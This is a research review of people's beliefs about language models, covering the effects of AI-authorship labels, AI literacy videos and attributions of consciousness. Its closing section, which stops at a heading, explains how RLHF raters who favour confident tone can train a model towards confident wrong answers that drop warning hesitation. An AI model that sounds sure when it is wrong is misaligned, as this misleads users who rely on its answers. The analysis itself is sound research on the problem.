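People tend to give a single verdict on whether a machine understands, even though its abilities vary. *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026) cites research in which users overgeneralized and made yes-or-no decisions about whether a language model could do something. It is more useful to ask how often the model will be right at the task at hand. A person is well calibrated if their estimate matches how often it is actually right.

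An average over all tasks can hide large errors. Suppose a chatbot corrects 80 sentences with 98% accuracy and answers 20 questions about voting with 67% accuracy. Its overall accuracy is about 92%. A user who expects 92% on every task looks perfectly calibrated on average, but underestimates the chatbot by 6 points on grammar. The same user overestimates it by 25 points on voting, where relying on a wrong answer could keep someone from casting a valid vote.

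A machine label can't correct this, because it stays the same while accuracy varies. It applied both to the service that got one in ten answers about voting wrong and to the one that got one in three wrong, and it applies to Claude whether the subject is prime numbers or polling places. The label does rule out a few things, such as a chatbot seeing for itself that a cafeteria is locked. It might also remind people that how hard a task is for humans is a poor guide to how well a machine will do it, but they still wouldn't know in which direction to adjust. The respondents in Vafa's survey knew the system was a machine, and at least one inferred from this that it would be good at sums.

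People would learn more from the model's name and its record on the same kind of task than from knowing that it is a machine, but a record takes time to build. A chatbot that gets a third of voting questions wrong still has about a 13% chance of answering five in a row correctly. Someone who cannot check the answers won't learn much from the wrong ones either.

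## Whether an AI label changes how far people believe a message

People who read a message online rarely know which model wrote it or how often that model is right, so a label saying a machine wrote it may be all they have to judge it by. The European Union's AI Act requires labels on some AI-generated content, and platforms such as TikTok have introduced their own. These labels should leave belief unchanged if the social-actors account is right, but should reduce it if knowing the source changes how people respond. Experiments have found both, partly because researchers have attached labels to very different things.

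### Policy arguments under three labels

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, tested labels on political arguments. In 2024 they asked 1,601 Americans to read an AI-generated message about one of four policies: geoengineering, drug imports, salaries for college athletes, or the liability of social media platforms. They told one group that an "expert AI model" had written the message, told another that a human policy expert had, and told a third nothing about the author. Everyone rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading.

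The messages moved people's views by 9.74 points on average. Of the participants who received an AI or human label, 92% believed it, but the labels did not significantly change how persuasive the message was, how accurate people judged it to be, or whether they would share it. Without a label, 39% thought a human had written the message, 31% thought an AI had, and the rest were unsure, so the AI label was new information to most readers.

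Compared with no label, the AI label changed the shift in support by 0.1 points (95% interval −1.7 to 2.0). Even at the low end of that interval, it removed less than a fifth of the messages' effect. The comparison with the human label is less clear. The AI label was 1.0 point less persuasive overall. Among people who believed what they were told, it was 1.8 points less persuasive, with an interval from −3.7 to 0.1. Older participants responded less favourably to the AI label than to the human one. But a law requiring labels on AI text would leave human text unlabelled, so the comparison with no label is the better guide to its effect.

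The word "expert" may have made the AI seem more authoritative than a plain label would have. Gallegos and colleagues also corrected factual errors in the messages and chose topics on which few people had firm views. Their participants came from an online panel whose members are relatively familiar with AI-generated text, and opinions of AI may have changed since 2024.

A newer experiment, reported in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), tested a label modelled on the European rules. A conversation with a chatbot raised support for a policy by 12.6 points without the label and 13.1 points with it. Of the people who saw the label, 97.8% remembered it afterwards. Many people may have guessed without the label that they were talking to a bot. According to the paper's full title, disclosing the chatbot's intent to persuade did reduce persuasion. *A light-touch AI literacy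 intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that short warnings that teach people about AI also cut persuasion, by 48%.

### Labels that readers miss

If people overlook a label, the lack of an effect can't show how they would respond to one they had noticed. König, Podszun and colleagues (2026) had this problem in a study in Germany, *Perceptions of AI‐generated informational texts and effects of the source*. They gave 774 adults a short text by ChatGPT about diets, supplements or snacks. For about half of them, a sentence directly below the text stated that ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence, had written it.

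König and colleagues asked participants whether the text had mentioned its author. Of the 383 people who had received the label, only 41.5% said yes, and 135 (35%) could name ChatGPT or AI. The question came after they had rated the text and written a message to a friend about it, so some may have noticed the label and then forgotten it.

Trust averaged 5.21 out of 7 with the label and 5.38 without it, which was not a significant difference. But if only the 35% who could name the source reacted to it, the gap of 0.17 points in the overall average would mean a drop of about half a point among them, which is not trivial. König and colleagues therefore also compared people who had noticed the source with those who had not, and still found no significant difference in trust. Those who had noticed were less willing to share the text, at 3.3 out of 7 compared with 3.8. However, these groups were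 not randomly assigned. The people who noticed had more education and knew more about nutrition, which could itself affect how they judged the text. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how readers respond to a label they see, though it is good evidence that readers miss a sentence under a text.

*Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026), a study of labels on relationship advice, had the same problem, with 31% of participants failing a recall check. Gallegos and colleagues' results do not have this weakness, since most of their participants evidently read the label and believed it.

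People also tend to leave out the label when they pass information on. Of the 569 people in the German experiment who wrote a usable message to a friend, only 17 mentioned AI, although about half of the participants had seen the label.

### Labels on fake images

Labels on images have had clearer effects. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, showed 7,579 Americans social media posts with AI-generated images that journalists or fact-checkers had flagged as misleading. One post suggested that Donald Trump had confronted police officers while under arrest. Each participant saw a single post, with or without a label, did unrelated tasks, and then rated how much they believed its claim. Labels lowered belief by 0.21 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.25 in the second.

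These averages combine several labels, some of which warned that the image was false, manipulated or misleading. In the first experiment, a label that said only that the image was AI-generated lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations (interval 0.03 to 0.24), about half as much as one that called the image manipulated. In the second, mentioning AI lowered belief by an average of 0.18 (interval 0.11 to 0.25), whether or not the label also warned that the image could mislead people. The plain AI label did not significantly reduce people's willingness to share the post in either experiment.

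In the chatbot experiment, 3.7 points on the support scale equaled 0.15 standard deviations, so the 90% interval rules out a reduction of more than about 0.08 standard deviations. Even a reduction of 0.18 falls outside that interval, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference between the two studies. But they measured different things, since support for a policy depends on a person's values as well as their beliefs.

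The effect on images is still small, given that every image was fake. A person who accepts that AI made the picture of the arrest no longer has the main reason the picture gave for believing the confrontation happened. Some participants said they had not noticed the label at first, and others may never have believed the post, in which case the label could not have reduced their belief by much.

Deepfakes, realistic videos of things that people never did or said, can still influence viewers who have been explicitly warned beforehand that the videos are fake. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) found this in three experiments, reported in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, using videos in which someone appeared to confess to a crime or a moral transgression.

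### Two experiments on conspiracy theories

Conversations that challenge false beliefs have also given conflicting results. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) had 955 people discuss a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief with GPT-4o, which was described to some participants as an AI and to others as an "expert". Confidence fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 points for the other beliefs, and the label made no significant difference. Neither did instructing the model to write more like a person.

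In the COVID-19 debates that Ballot and colleagues ran, by contrast, the chatbot changed people's minds nearly twice as much when they thought it was human. In both studies, the conversations worked under an AI label, and people did not need to think of their partner as an impartial machine to be persuaded. The results differ on whether the label weakens the effect.

One possible reason is that Boissin and colleagues never said the expert was human. In their comments afterwards, 45% of the people in that group clearly described a human partner and 21% suspected an AI, while the rest wrote too little to tell. A contrast this weak could hide a modest effect, but removing the people who suspected an AI did not change the result. Ballot and colleagues made their human label more convincing by adding backstories, delays and occasional spelling mistakes.

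The two groups of participants also differed. Ballot and colleagues recruited people with negative attitudes to COVID-19 vaccines, who may have suspected a chatbot of repeating an official line. Participants saw the AI as less neutral, and in a statistical analysis this accounted for about two-thirds of the gap between the labels. But they rated neutrality after the debate, so some may have called their partner neutral because it had persuaded them.

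The gap is also less certain by another measure. Ballot and colleagues found that confidence fell below the midpoint of the scale for 12% of people under the AI label and 18% under the human one, which was not a significant difference.

### Why some labels lower belief

The simplest way to reconcile these results is to suppose that a label matters when a message relies on being authentic, and much less when people can check what it says. A photograph supports a claim because a camera was there to record the event, which isn't true of an AI-generated image. An argument for paying college athletes does not depend on its author in the same way, because readers can consider the reasons for themselves.

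Fu, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *From AI labels to trust*, showed 617 people an accurate AI-generated video explaining the Pomodoro method, which divides work into timed sessions. A label on the screen made the video seem less authentic but did not significantly change people's trust in it or their intention to use the method. This is only weak evidence that labels leave trust unchanged, because the estimated effect on trust was also negative, and the questions about trust and authenticity overlapped so much that they may not have measured separate things.

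Text can also depend on its sources being real, as when it quotes a professor or cites a study. Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) tested such a text in the second of the two experiments in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, which involved 1,223 Americans in total. Participants read an article in favour of trickle-down economics, the idea that tax cuts for companies and the rich benefit everyone. The article included made-up experts and statistics supplied by ChatGPT. Its byline named either ChatGPT or a human author, Alex Kennedy.

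The article with invented experts influenced readers under both names, even though knowing that language models invent sources would have given readers a reason to doubt it under ChatGPT's. If anything, it had slightly more influence under ChatGPT's name. The same was true of a one-sided article without invented experts in the first experiment. Each group had only about 100 people, so an effect as small as the one Wittenberg and colleagues found could have gone undetected. Reading a passage about AI's tendency to make things up lowered people's trust in AI generally but didn't significantly reduce the article's influence. A correction that challenged the article's content did, though its effect was not significantly larger than the passage's.

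These results make it harder to attribute the difference to whether the content is true. Gallegos and colleagues used accurate messages and suggested that people find factual arguments convincing whoever makes them. But Spearing and colleagues used misleading messages and also found no effect of the byline. Readers cannot respond to a claim's falsehood unless something makes them notice it. They may wonder whether an image is real but not think to ask, when reading a fluent argument, whether its professor exists.

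The label's effect also depends on what people take it to mean. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, ran two experiments with 4,976 people in total. In the second, they explained the label to some participants. When they said that AI had only polished a journalist's text or written a first draft, the label had no significant effect on ratings of the headlines. When they said that AI had chosen the topic and written the whole article, ratings fell by about as much as when they gave no explanation. People apparently assume that "AI-generated" means no journalist was involved.

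*When news is “written by artificial intelligence”* (Licenji and Hoxha, 2026), a review of 47 studies, similarly found no difference between news attributed to AI and news attributed to people in most of the usable comparisons. Scepticism seemed more likely when a disclosure implied full automation and did not mention human oversight, but only ten of the studies had tested disclosures. The label in the study by Gallegos and colleagues gave almost the opposite impression by describing the AI as an expert. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that other information about a model, in this case that it was politically biased, can make it less convincing.

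### Mixing true and false messages

A label that leaves belief in accurate text unchanged does no harm. Gallegos and colleagues had corrected their messages, and a nutritional scientist had checked the texts in the German experiment, so readers who still believed them made no mistake. A label that made them doubt the same texts would have left them worse informed. In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Long, Oyewole and colleagues report that people found a public health message less credible and retained 17% less of its information when told at the start that AI had generated it. However, the early disclosure protected the credibility of the institution behind the message.

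Wittenberg and colleagues' experiments have the opposite limitation, because every image was misleading. The results therefore cannot show whether the labels helped people tell true messages from false ones or only made them warier. Testing this would require a mixture of true and false messages.

Altay and Gilardi used such a mixture in their first experiment. They showed 1,976 Americans headlines for sixteen stories, eight true ones from mainstream news outlets and eight false ones from fact-checking websites. For each story, participants saw either a human-written headline or one by ChatGPT. Some participants rated how accurate the headlines were, and others rated how likely they would be to share them, both on six-point scales.

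Without labels, people rated true headlines 1.32 points more accurate than false ones. Labelling ChatGPT's headlines as AI-generated lowered their accuracy ratings by 0.21 points on average. The drop was similar for true and false headlines, so the label made people slightly warier but no better at telling them apart. The label also lowered ratings when the researchers put it on human-written headlines.

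A "False" label, by contrast, lowered the accuracy ratings of false headlines by 0.58 points and did not significantly affect those of true ones, which would widen the gap between them to about 1.9 points. Its effect on accuracy and sharing combined was 9.33% of the scale, more than three times the AI label's 2.66%. But someone has to find out which headlines are false before attaching it.

In a study published in the *Journal of Science Communication* in March 2026, Lin and Zhang asked 433 people to judge accurate and misleading science posts. An AI label made the accurate posts less credible and the misleading ones more credible, so people became worse at telling them apart. According to ScienceBlog's *AI Disclosure Labels Reduce Trust in True Science Posts*, GPT-4 wrote all the posts in the style of the Chinese platform Weibo, and the label was a red notice at the top that began with "Attention".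 Li and Yang (2024) also found that labels could slightly raise the perceived accuracy of misinformation, but they found no negative effect on how people saw content generally.

It is unclear why a label would make a false post more believable. Each of Lin and Zhang's participants judged only eight posts, so quirks of a few rumours could explain part of the result. Altay and Gilardi found no such effect in their larger experiment.

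In both of these mixed tests, AI authorship was no clue to whether a message was true, because ChatGPT had written headlines for both true and false stories, and GPT-4 had written both true and false science posts. The label could therefore improve people's judgement only by making them look more carefully, and a headline contains little to examine. On a website where AI-generated posts were more often false than other posts, trusting the labelled ones less would itself help people tell true from false.

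A longer argument gives a careful reader more to check, such as a cited study or a step in the reasoning. Nobody seems to have run the mixed test on arguments like those Gallegos and colleagues used, with sound and unsound versions of each and enough time for readers to check them.

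## Whether learning how a language model works changes what people attribute to it

Readers can learn from a label that a machine produced a message, but not how. Weizenbaum expected people to stop seeing ELIZA as intelligent once they understood its rules. People who teach AI literacy, meaning what AI systems are and how they work, hope for much the same effect. Experiments so far suggest that a short lesson does little to reduce how much of a mind people attribute to language models, but may make people less willing to accept an answer that contradicts itself.

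### Machines, tools and companions

Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, compared three ways of describing language models. In November 2024 they recruited 470 American adults with no programming experience and at most basic knowledge of AI. They randomly assigned them to watch one of three animated videos, each less than five minutes long, or no video. The same narrator voiced all three videos and mentioned in each that models learn from enormous amounts of text. The main section of each video was different, and was based on one of the philosopher Daniel Dennett's three ways of explaining complex behaviour: by mechanism, by purpose or by intentions.

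In the machine video, the narrator explained that a model writes by predicting one word at a time. Given "My favorite summer activity is going to the…", it uses clues such as "summer" to assign a probability to every word in its vocabulary, then picks one of the most likely, perhaps "beach". The tool video covered what models are good for and how to word a request. In the companion video, the narrator compared talking to a model with talking to "a close friend who truly cares about you", and ended by calling models "social and intelligent beings".

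Participants then rated how much language models have each of 40 mental capacities, on a scale from 1 to 7. Chen and her colleagues used a statistical method to sort the capacities into three groups according to which ratings rose and fell together. The "emotional" group also includes having free will and holding beliefs.

| Average rating, from 1 to 7 | Companion video | Everyone else |
| --- | --- | --- |
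| All 40 capacities | 2.76 | 2.40 |
| Cognitive, such as reasoning and remembering | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional, such as having intentions and being self-aware | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological | 1.14 | 1.12 |
| How human-like models are | 2.62 | 2.15 |

The companion video raised the overall rating by 0.36 points, or roughly 0.4 standard deviations, judging by the published confidence intervals. The effect remained when the researchers left out the five capacities the narrator had mentioned, so people were doing more than repeating what they had heard.

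The machine video had no detectable effect on these ratings. One reason may be that the emotional ratings were already low. They averaged 1.75 on a scale that starts at 1, so most people already doubted that language models have emotional capacities. The cognitive ratings had much more room to fall, but learning that a model predicts words doesn't imply that it can't do computations or know things, so viewers could accept the explanation without changing their ratings. People who watched a video were, on average, more confident in their ratings than people who hadn't (4.95 compared with 4.47), even though two of the three videos had not changed the ratings themselves.

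The companion video worked by making claims about what models are like, and humanlike wording alone seems to have much less effect. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave people seven or eight pages of articles about either language models or recommendation systems. Some read that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while others read that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". Among the 815 participants, the wording made no substantial difference to opinions about, for example, who is responsible when AI causes harm or whether humans might lose control of it. A set of articles warning of catastrophe did shift opinions, so the survey could detect a change. However, Hou and colleagues did not ask about mental capacities, and their results do not rule out a small effect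 that builds up over years of reading.

### How many people think ChatGPT is conscious

A widely reported survey seems to contradict the low ratings of feeling. In July 2023 Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming asked 300 Americans whether ChatGPT could be conscious. Respondents answered on a scale from 1, meaning that ChatGPT "clearly does not have conscious experiences", to 100, and two-thirds chose a number above 1. The University of Waterloo's summary said that two-thirds of people think AI tools have some degree of consciousness and can have feelings and memories. But a person who chose 3 was probably expressing slight doubt, not a belief that ChatGPT has feelings.

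In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) put the same question to 410 Americans in the summer of 2024. 43% chose 1, compared with 33% a year earlier. The researchers suspect that the drop in ratings reflects differences between the two samples. The average was 21.5, but half chose 6 or less. Participants also rated ChatGPT on ten capacities related to intelligence, such as planning, and ten related to experience, such as happiness. The averages were 59 and 12 out of 100, the same contrast that Chen and her colleagues found.

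A question with fewer answer options produced different results. In a 2024 survey by the Sentience Institute, which Elgan (2026) cites in *How to dehumanize AI chatbots*, 17% of American adults believed that sentient AI already exists and 38% were unsure.

In the 2023 survey, people who used ChatGPT more often attributed more consciousness to it. Colombatto told the student newspaper Imprint (*Tool or conscious entity?*) that the researchers had expected the opposite, because frequent users might come to see ChatGPT as a tool. Using ChatGPT may make it seem conscious, or people who think it is conscious may enjoy using it more. The later study complicates both explanations. Once Colombatto and colleagues accounted for other kinds of AI use, people who often used ordinary chatbots attributed no more consciousness to ChatGPT than others did, but people who often used companion apps such as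 Replika attributed more.

### What AI researchers believe

If knowing how a language model works kept people from attributing a mind to it, AI researchers should be far more sceptical than everyone else. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) surveyed 582 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and 825 American adults in May 2024. They asked how likely it was that some AI system already had subjective experience, meaning that it could perceive or feel things from its own point of view. The median answer was 1% among researchers and 5% among the public. The averages were higher, at 12% and 16%, because a minority in each group thought it fairly likely.

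Researchers and the public did not differ significantly in their forecasts for the rest of the century. Researchers gave a median probability of 10% that AI will never have subjective experience, compared with the public's 25%. Evidently, people who know how current systems work do not necessarily conclude that no machine could feel.

The groups did disagree about whether certain tasks require subjective experience. Most of the public thought an AI would need it to work as a therapist or a judge, or to write a complex book. Most researchers did not think so for any task on the list. Someone who holds the public's view has a reason to conclude that a chatbot feels something if it gives good therapeutic advice. Researchers are less likely to draw that conclusion, and a lesson could plausibly teach other people to question it. But the survey can't show that technical training caused the difference,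 since people who become AI researchers may have thought this way beforehand.

It also recorded considered opinions, which may not match what people feel during a conversation. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, argue that people attribute human traits to technology automatically and unconsciously, even when they have advanced technical expertise. They analysed hundreds of thousands of research articles and found that humanlike terms for language models are common and spreading. These terms are weak evidence of what researchers believe, because a researcher can write that a model "hallucinates" without thinking that it perceives anything.

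In 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer whose job included chatting with a language model called LaMDA, became convinced that it was sentient. Gleick's *Your Chatbot Is Not Your Friend* describes how the evolutionary biologist Richard Dawkins, who follows the philosophical literature on consciousness, gave Claude the text of an unpublished novel in 2026. Dawkins was so impressed by Claude's understanding that he told it, "You may not know you are conscious, but you bloody well are!"

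These cases show that relevant knowledge does not always prevent people from attributing a mind to a machine. They don't show how often it fails, because people rarely write articles about engineers who chat with a model all day without coming to believe it has a mind. It is also unclear whether Dawkins made a mistake that a lesson could correct. Further questions about the novel would test whether Claude had understood it, but would not settle whether Claude is conscious.

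### Answers that contradict themselves

Nine months after the first study, Chen and colleagues tested whether the videos also affected how much people relied on a language model. They assigned 604 new participants, who used language models no more than twice a week, to watch one of the same three videos or none. Each participant answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether food takes 7 or 30 seconds to reach the stomach. Each question came with a response of about 100 words from a fictional model called Theta. Half of the responses gave the right answer and, independently, half contradicted themselves. One, for example, stated that people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, then that the Jamaican government has completely banned diving there, and then that licensed companies run dives.

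The researchers measured reliance by how often participants gave the same answer as Theta. The videos made no significant difference to overall agreement, which was between 74% and 77% in every group. But people who watched the machine video were more sensitive to contradictions. They agreed with 87% of Theta's consistent responses and 57% of its inconsistent ones, a gap of 30 points, compared with 23 points across all participants. A contradiction reduced the odds of agreement (the ratio of agreeing to disagreeing) by about 65% among people who saw no video and by about 81% among those who saw the machine video.

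If the video had made people more suspicious in general, agreement with the consistent responses would have fallen too, but it did not. Chen and her colleagues did not test why the video reduced agreement only with the contradictory ones. People may interpret a contradiction charitably when they imagine a speaker behind it, as a psychiatrist's patient assumes there is a reason for an odd question. Someone who has just learned that a model picks its words one by one from a list of likely candidates may find it easier to treat the contradiction as a fault.

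Noticing contradictions could not make participants more accurate in this experiment, because Theta's inconsistent responses were right as often as its consistent ones. Participants answered only about 46% of the questions correctly, slightly worse than chance, perhaps because the questions invited wrong guesses. Outside the laboratory, an answer that contradicts itself is probably more likely to be wrong, so noticing contradictions should help. But it does not help people detect wrong answers that are coherent, and participants agreed with most of those. The effect also comes from a single experiment in which half the responses contradicted themselves, far more than a user would normally see.

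The companion video again raised attributions, on a shorter list of ten capacities, but using Theta partly reversed this. Among people who had seen the companion video, the average cognitive rating fell from 5.83 before the question task to 5.41 after it. It also fell in the tool group, from 5.33 to 4.79, although there was no clear change across all groups combined. A few minutes with an unreliable model may therefore have lowered people's estimate of its abilities when an explanation of word prediction had not. Colombatto and colleagues cite an experiment in which experience instead had the opposite effect, with as few as three of ChatGPT's answers leading readers to attribute greater mental capacities to it.

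### Why beliefs and reliance come apart

The companion video made people credit models with more of a mind but did not make them rely on Theta more, perhaps because most of the capacities have little to do with the questions. Having intentions, for example, would not help a model know the speed at which food travels. Participants also knew too little to answer confidently by themselves, so even those with a low opinion of language models had a reason to accept a plausible answer.

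An experiment by Colombatto and her colleagues suggests another reason. Participants answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, they saw what they believed was ChatGPT's choice and could change their own. The advice actually came from people who had taken the test earlier. Both the advice and the participants' first answers were right about 62% of the time. When the two conflicted, participants switched 58% of the time.

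People who credited ChatGPT with more intelligence took its advice more often. Among those who credited it with little capacity for experience, an intelligence rating 10 points higher went with about 3 percentage points more switching to its advice. People who credited it with more capacity for feelings took its advice slightly less often. The researchers suggest that they may have expected an emotional system to be more volatile or biased. People who attributed more consciousness to ChatGPT did not take its advice more often, and there was strong evidence against a positive relationship, but they did tend to say they trusted it more in general (a correlation of 0.25). Judging by the questionnaire alone, one would therefore have expected belief in machine consciousness to make people rely on machines, but their behaviour did not show this.

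The companion video raised cognitive and emotional ratings by the same amount, 0.53 points. If the cognitive increase made people more willing to accept Theta's answers and the emotional increase made them less willing, the two effects could have cancelled out. People also trusted the output of language models less after the companion video (4.31 out of 7) than after the tool video (4.77), which fits this idea. But Colombatto and her colleagues measured correlations in a quiz about populations, where feelings are irrelevant. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to leave a partner might give its advice more weight because it seems to feel something.

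In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) found that a model's competence predicted how much people trusted it but not how humanlike they thought it was, while its warmth predicted both. A lesson that persuades people that a chatbot has no feelings may therefore not change how competent they think it is, which is the belief that matters most for factual advice.

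That belief was not well founded in the population quiz. People who had received more accurate advice did not rate ChatGPT as more intelligent or follow it more often, though the task gave them little chance to learn how good it was. People who credited ChatGPT with more intelligence were more likely to follow its advice, but following it did not help. Participants' final answers were right 63% of the time, no better than their first ones.

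### Knowledge, desire and the detection of agents

Supporters of AI literacy can reply that a five-minute animation teaches too little. Olivia Guest, a cognitive scientist, and colleagues advocate "critical AI literacy". *Critical AI*, a page on Guest's website, olivia.science, defines it as the knowledge required for "an expert-level critical perspective", which would let people tell hype from real claims in theoretical computer science. Students would learn, for instance, why Guest and colleagues think that the goal of building humanlike systems depends on circular reasoning and anthropomorphism, the attribution of human traits to things that aren't human. Such teaching would draw on computer science and cognitive science, and would have to be free of interference from the technology industry.

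No experiment described here tests a programme like that. The survey of AI researchers doesn't either, since Guest and colleagues think many AI students and academics have themselves absorbed an uncritical ideology. This is a fair reason not to treat technical experts as the model of a literate public. It also makes the proposal harder to assess, because supporters can always explain a failure among experts by saying they learned the wrong things. Supporters could avoid this by stating in advance what a graduate of their course should do differently when using a chatbot.

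4TU.Ethics and Technology describes the work of Guest and colleagues as the strongest version of the literacy position, but objects that harmful attachment often comes from desire rather than ignorance. Black and Johanssen (2025) examine an exchange in which a chatbot and its user each seem to wonder what the other wants. They interpret it as expressing human desire, where others would see only a factual error by the machine. *The dialectic of desire* argues that people's relations with chatbots depend partly on a desire not to know. If that is right, more information is a poor remedy, because people have a motive to ignore it.

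Some evidence fits the desire view, including the lasting link that Guingrich and Graziano found between wanting company and seeing human qualities in Replika. The link between companion apps and attributions of consciousness also fits, although it could arise because the makers design those apps to seem conscious. A direct test would give the same lesson on how chatbots work to people with a strong and a weak wish for company, then measure their attachment some weeks later. The desire view predicts that both groups would pass a quiz on the lesson, but that the group with the stronger wish for company would remain as attached as before. The view does much less to explain why someone with no feelings about a chatbot would copy a wrong date from it.

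In *The Double-Edged Sword of Anthropomorphism in LLMs*, Reinecke, Ting and colleagues (2025) trace the difficulty to how people detect other minds. They start from the theory that evolution made humans too ready to detect agents, since taking the wind for a lion does little harm but failing to notice a real lion may be fatal. Language is an especially strong sign of an agent. In one experiment, infants about a year old watched an adult converse with a furry box that answered in beeps. When the box turned, the infants followed its "gaze" as they would a person's. In a blog post, *Humanizing Chatbots Is Hard To Resist*, Reinecke says the tendency to humanize chatbots may be irresistible, and doubts that a line of text saying ChatGPT can make mistakes is enough to protect users.

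One of the group's own examples supports a more hopeful conclusion. In an experiment they describe, people walked through a virtual forest looking for other beings, though there were none. They reported more beings in mist than in clear conditions, but what they had been led to expect mattered more. People who believed they had a 95% chance of meeting someone reported beings more often than those who believed the chance was 5%. If expectations affect so strongly whether people detect agents, teaching that changes those expectations could also have an effect. Reinecke and colleagues draw a similar lesson about Lemoine, whose questions to LaMDA assumed that it was sentient.

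People can also detect an agent without believing that one is there. Reinecke mentions a classic film of moving shapes that nearly all viewers described as fighting or chasing each other, though presumably none of them believed the shapes were agents. *The Embodied Hijack* (2026) cites a review that found that people ascribe beliefs and goals to artificial systems while acknowledging that the systems lack them. Some of this may be harmless shorthand, or even useful. As *Three frameworks for AI mentality* points out, a good way to predict what ChatGPT will write is to think of it as a helpful assistant with beliefs and goals to match. Most users have no practical way to make that prediction from an account of word probabilities.

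Bhat and Long combine the two approaches by building literacy into the product. They argue that simulated typing, an affirming tone and displays of memory create an illusion of care, and they propose design principles to counter it. Reinecke also assigns much of the responsibility to developers, because they decide, for example, whether a model refers to itself as "I". Designing products this way would help people who never take a course, but a company whose users enjoy the illusion has little commercial reason to do so.

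### What a lesson can teach

A patient reader could work out from ELIZA's rules exactly what the program would do. The explanation in the machine video doesn't let viewers do this for a language model, because it would apply equally to a model that failed at simple arithmetic and to one that helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. Teaching people about word prediction can correct false beliefs, such as that someone is typing or that a fluent answer must come from a reliable source, but they can't tell from it whether the answer about Port Royal is right.

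Lessons about language models' errors come closer to what users need. Reinecke and colleagues propose one modelled on "inoculation" against misinformation. A teacher would explain how the models work and why they sometimes make things up. The class would then read a mostly accurate AI-written analysis of *Hamlet*, and the teacher would reveal that one scene it discusses doesn't exist. The teacher might also explain the human tendency to see minds in machines. Nobody has yet shown that this works for chatbots, and similar attempts have had mixed results. Short warnings about AI made it less politically persuasive, but Spearing and colleagues' passage about AI making things up did not significantly reduce a misleading article's influence.

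Part of the difficulty is that many people already know that chatbots can give false information. According to Reinecke and colleagues, students report being aware of this but generally don't know how often it happens. Seeing a chatbot invent one scene in *Hamlet* would not teach them this. They could learn more by judging twenty of a model's analyses, some sound and some flawed, and then comparing their verdicts with the teacher's. They would see how often the model was wrong and how many of its mistakes they had missed. The figures would apply only to that model and that kind of essay, so the class would have to repeat the exercise when either changed.

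## What happens when raters know they are judging a machine

AI companies pay people to compare models' answers, then train the models on those comparisons. These raters normally know that a machine wrote both answers, so any mistakes they make are ones that this knowledge didn't prevent. Their mistakes also affect the model's users, because training on the raters' choices teaches the model to give the kinds of answers they favoured.

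### From a choice to a score

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A rater reads a request and two answers and picks the better one. A reward model learns from thousands of these choices to score answers so that the scores predict which one a rater would pick. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. A penalty keeps the language model from changing too much during this training.

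Some of these choices come from Chatbot Arena, a public website that ranks models by visitors' votes. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes the procedure. A visitor types a request, sees answers from "Model A" and "Model B", and votes for one, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Voters therefore know they are judging machines, but they can't take either model's record into account.

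Most reward models use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If r_A and r_B are the scores of two answers, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning, and an answer that leads by 1 has a 73% chance. Suppose, with invented figures, that correctness adds 1 to an answer's score and a confident tone adds 1.5. A wrong but confident answer then leads a right but hesitant one by 0.5, so it wins 62% of the time.

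Now suppose the rater distrusts machines and takes 2 points off both answers. The scores become −1 and −0.5, so the difference is still 0.5 and the wrong answer still wins 62% of the time. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) note in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that this holds generally. Comparisons reveal only differences between scores, so the reward model can't detect a discount that applies equally to both answers.

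| What the invented rater does | Right, hesitant answer | Wrong, confident answer | Wrong answer wins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gives confidence its full weight | 1 | 1.5 | 62% |
| Takes 2 points off both answers | −1 | −0.5 | 62% |
| Gives confidence a third of its weight | 1 | 0.5 | 38% |

Knowing that a machine wrote the answers helps only if it changes how much weight the rater gives to tone. A rater might count confidence for less, reasoning that a language model can sound sure of anything. General wariness does at least lead raters to reject more wrong answers when they judge answers one at a time, but it has no effect when they must choose between two.

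Training can enlarge the raters' bias. Shapira and colleagues analyse an idealized form of training that multiplies each answer's relative probability by exp(βr), where r is the answer's score and β is how strongly training favours high scores. If the model would otherwise give the two answers equally often, it gives the wrong one 62% of the time at β = 1 and 88% at β = 4.

The example leaves out an answer that is both right and confident, which would score 2.5 and beat the other two. Raters with this bias would therefore still push the model towards correct answers when it can produce them. The bias does most harm on questions the model can't answer, because raters must then choose between a confident wrong answer and a hesitant one, and they pick the confident one 82% of the time. Training then removes the hesitation that could have warned the user.

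### Confident answers and missed errors

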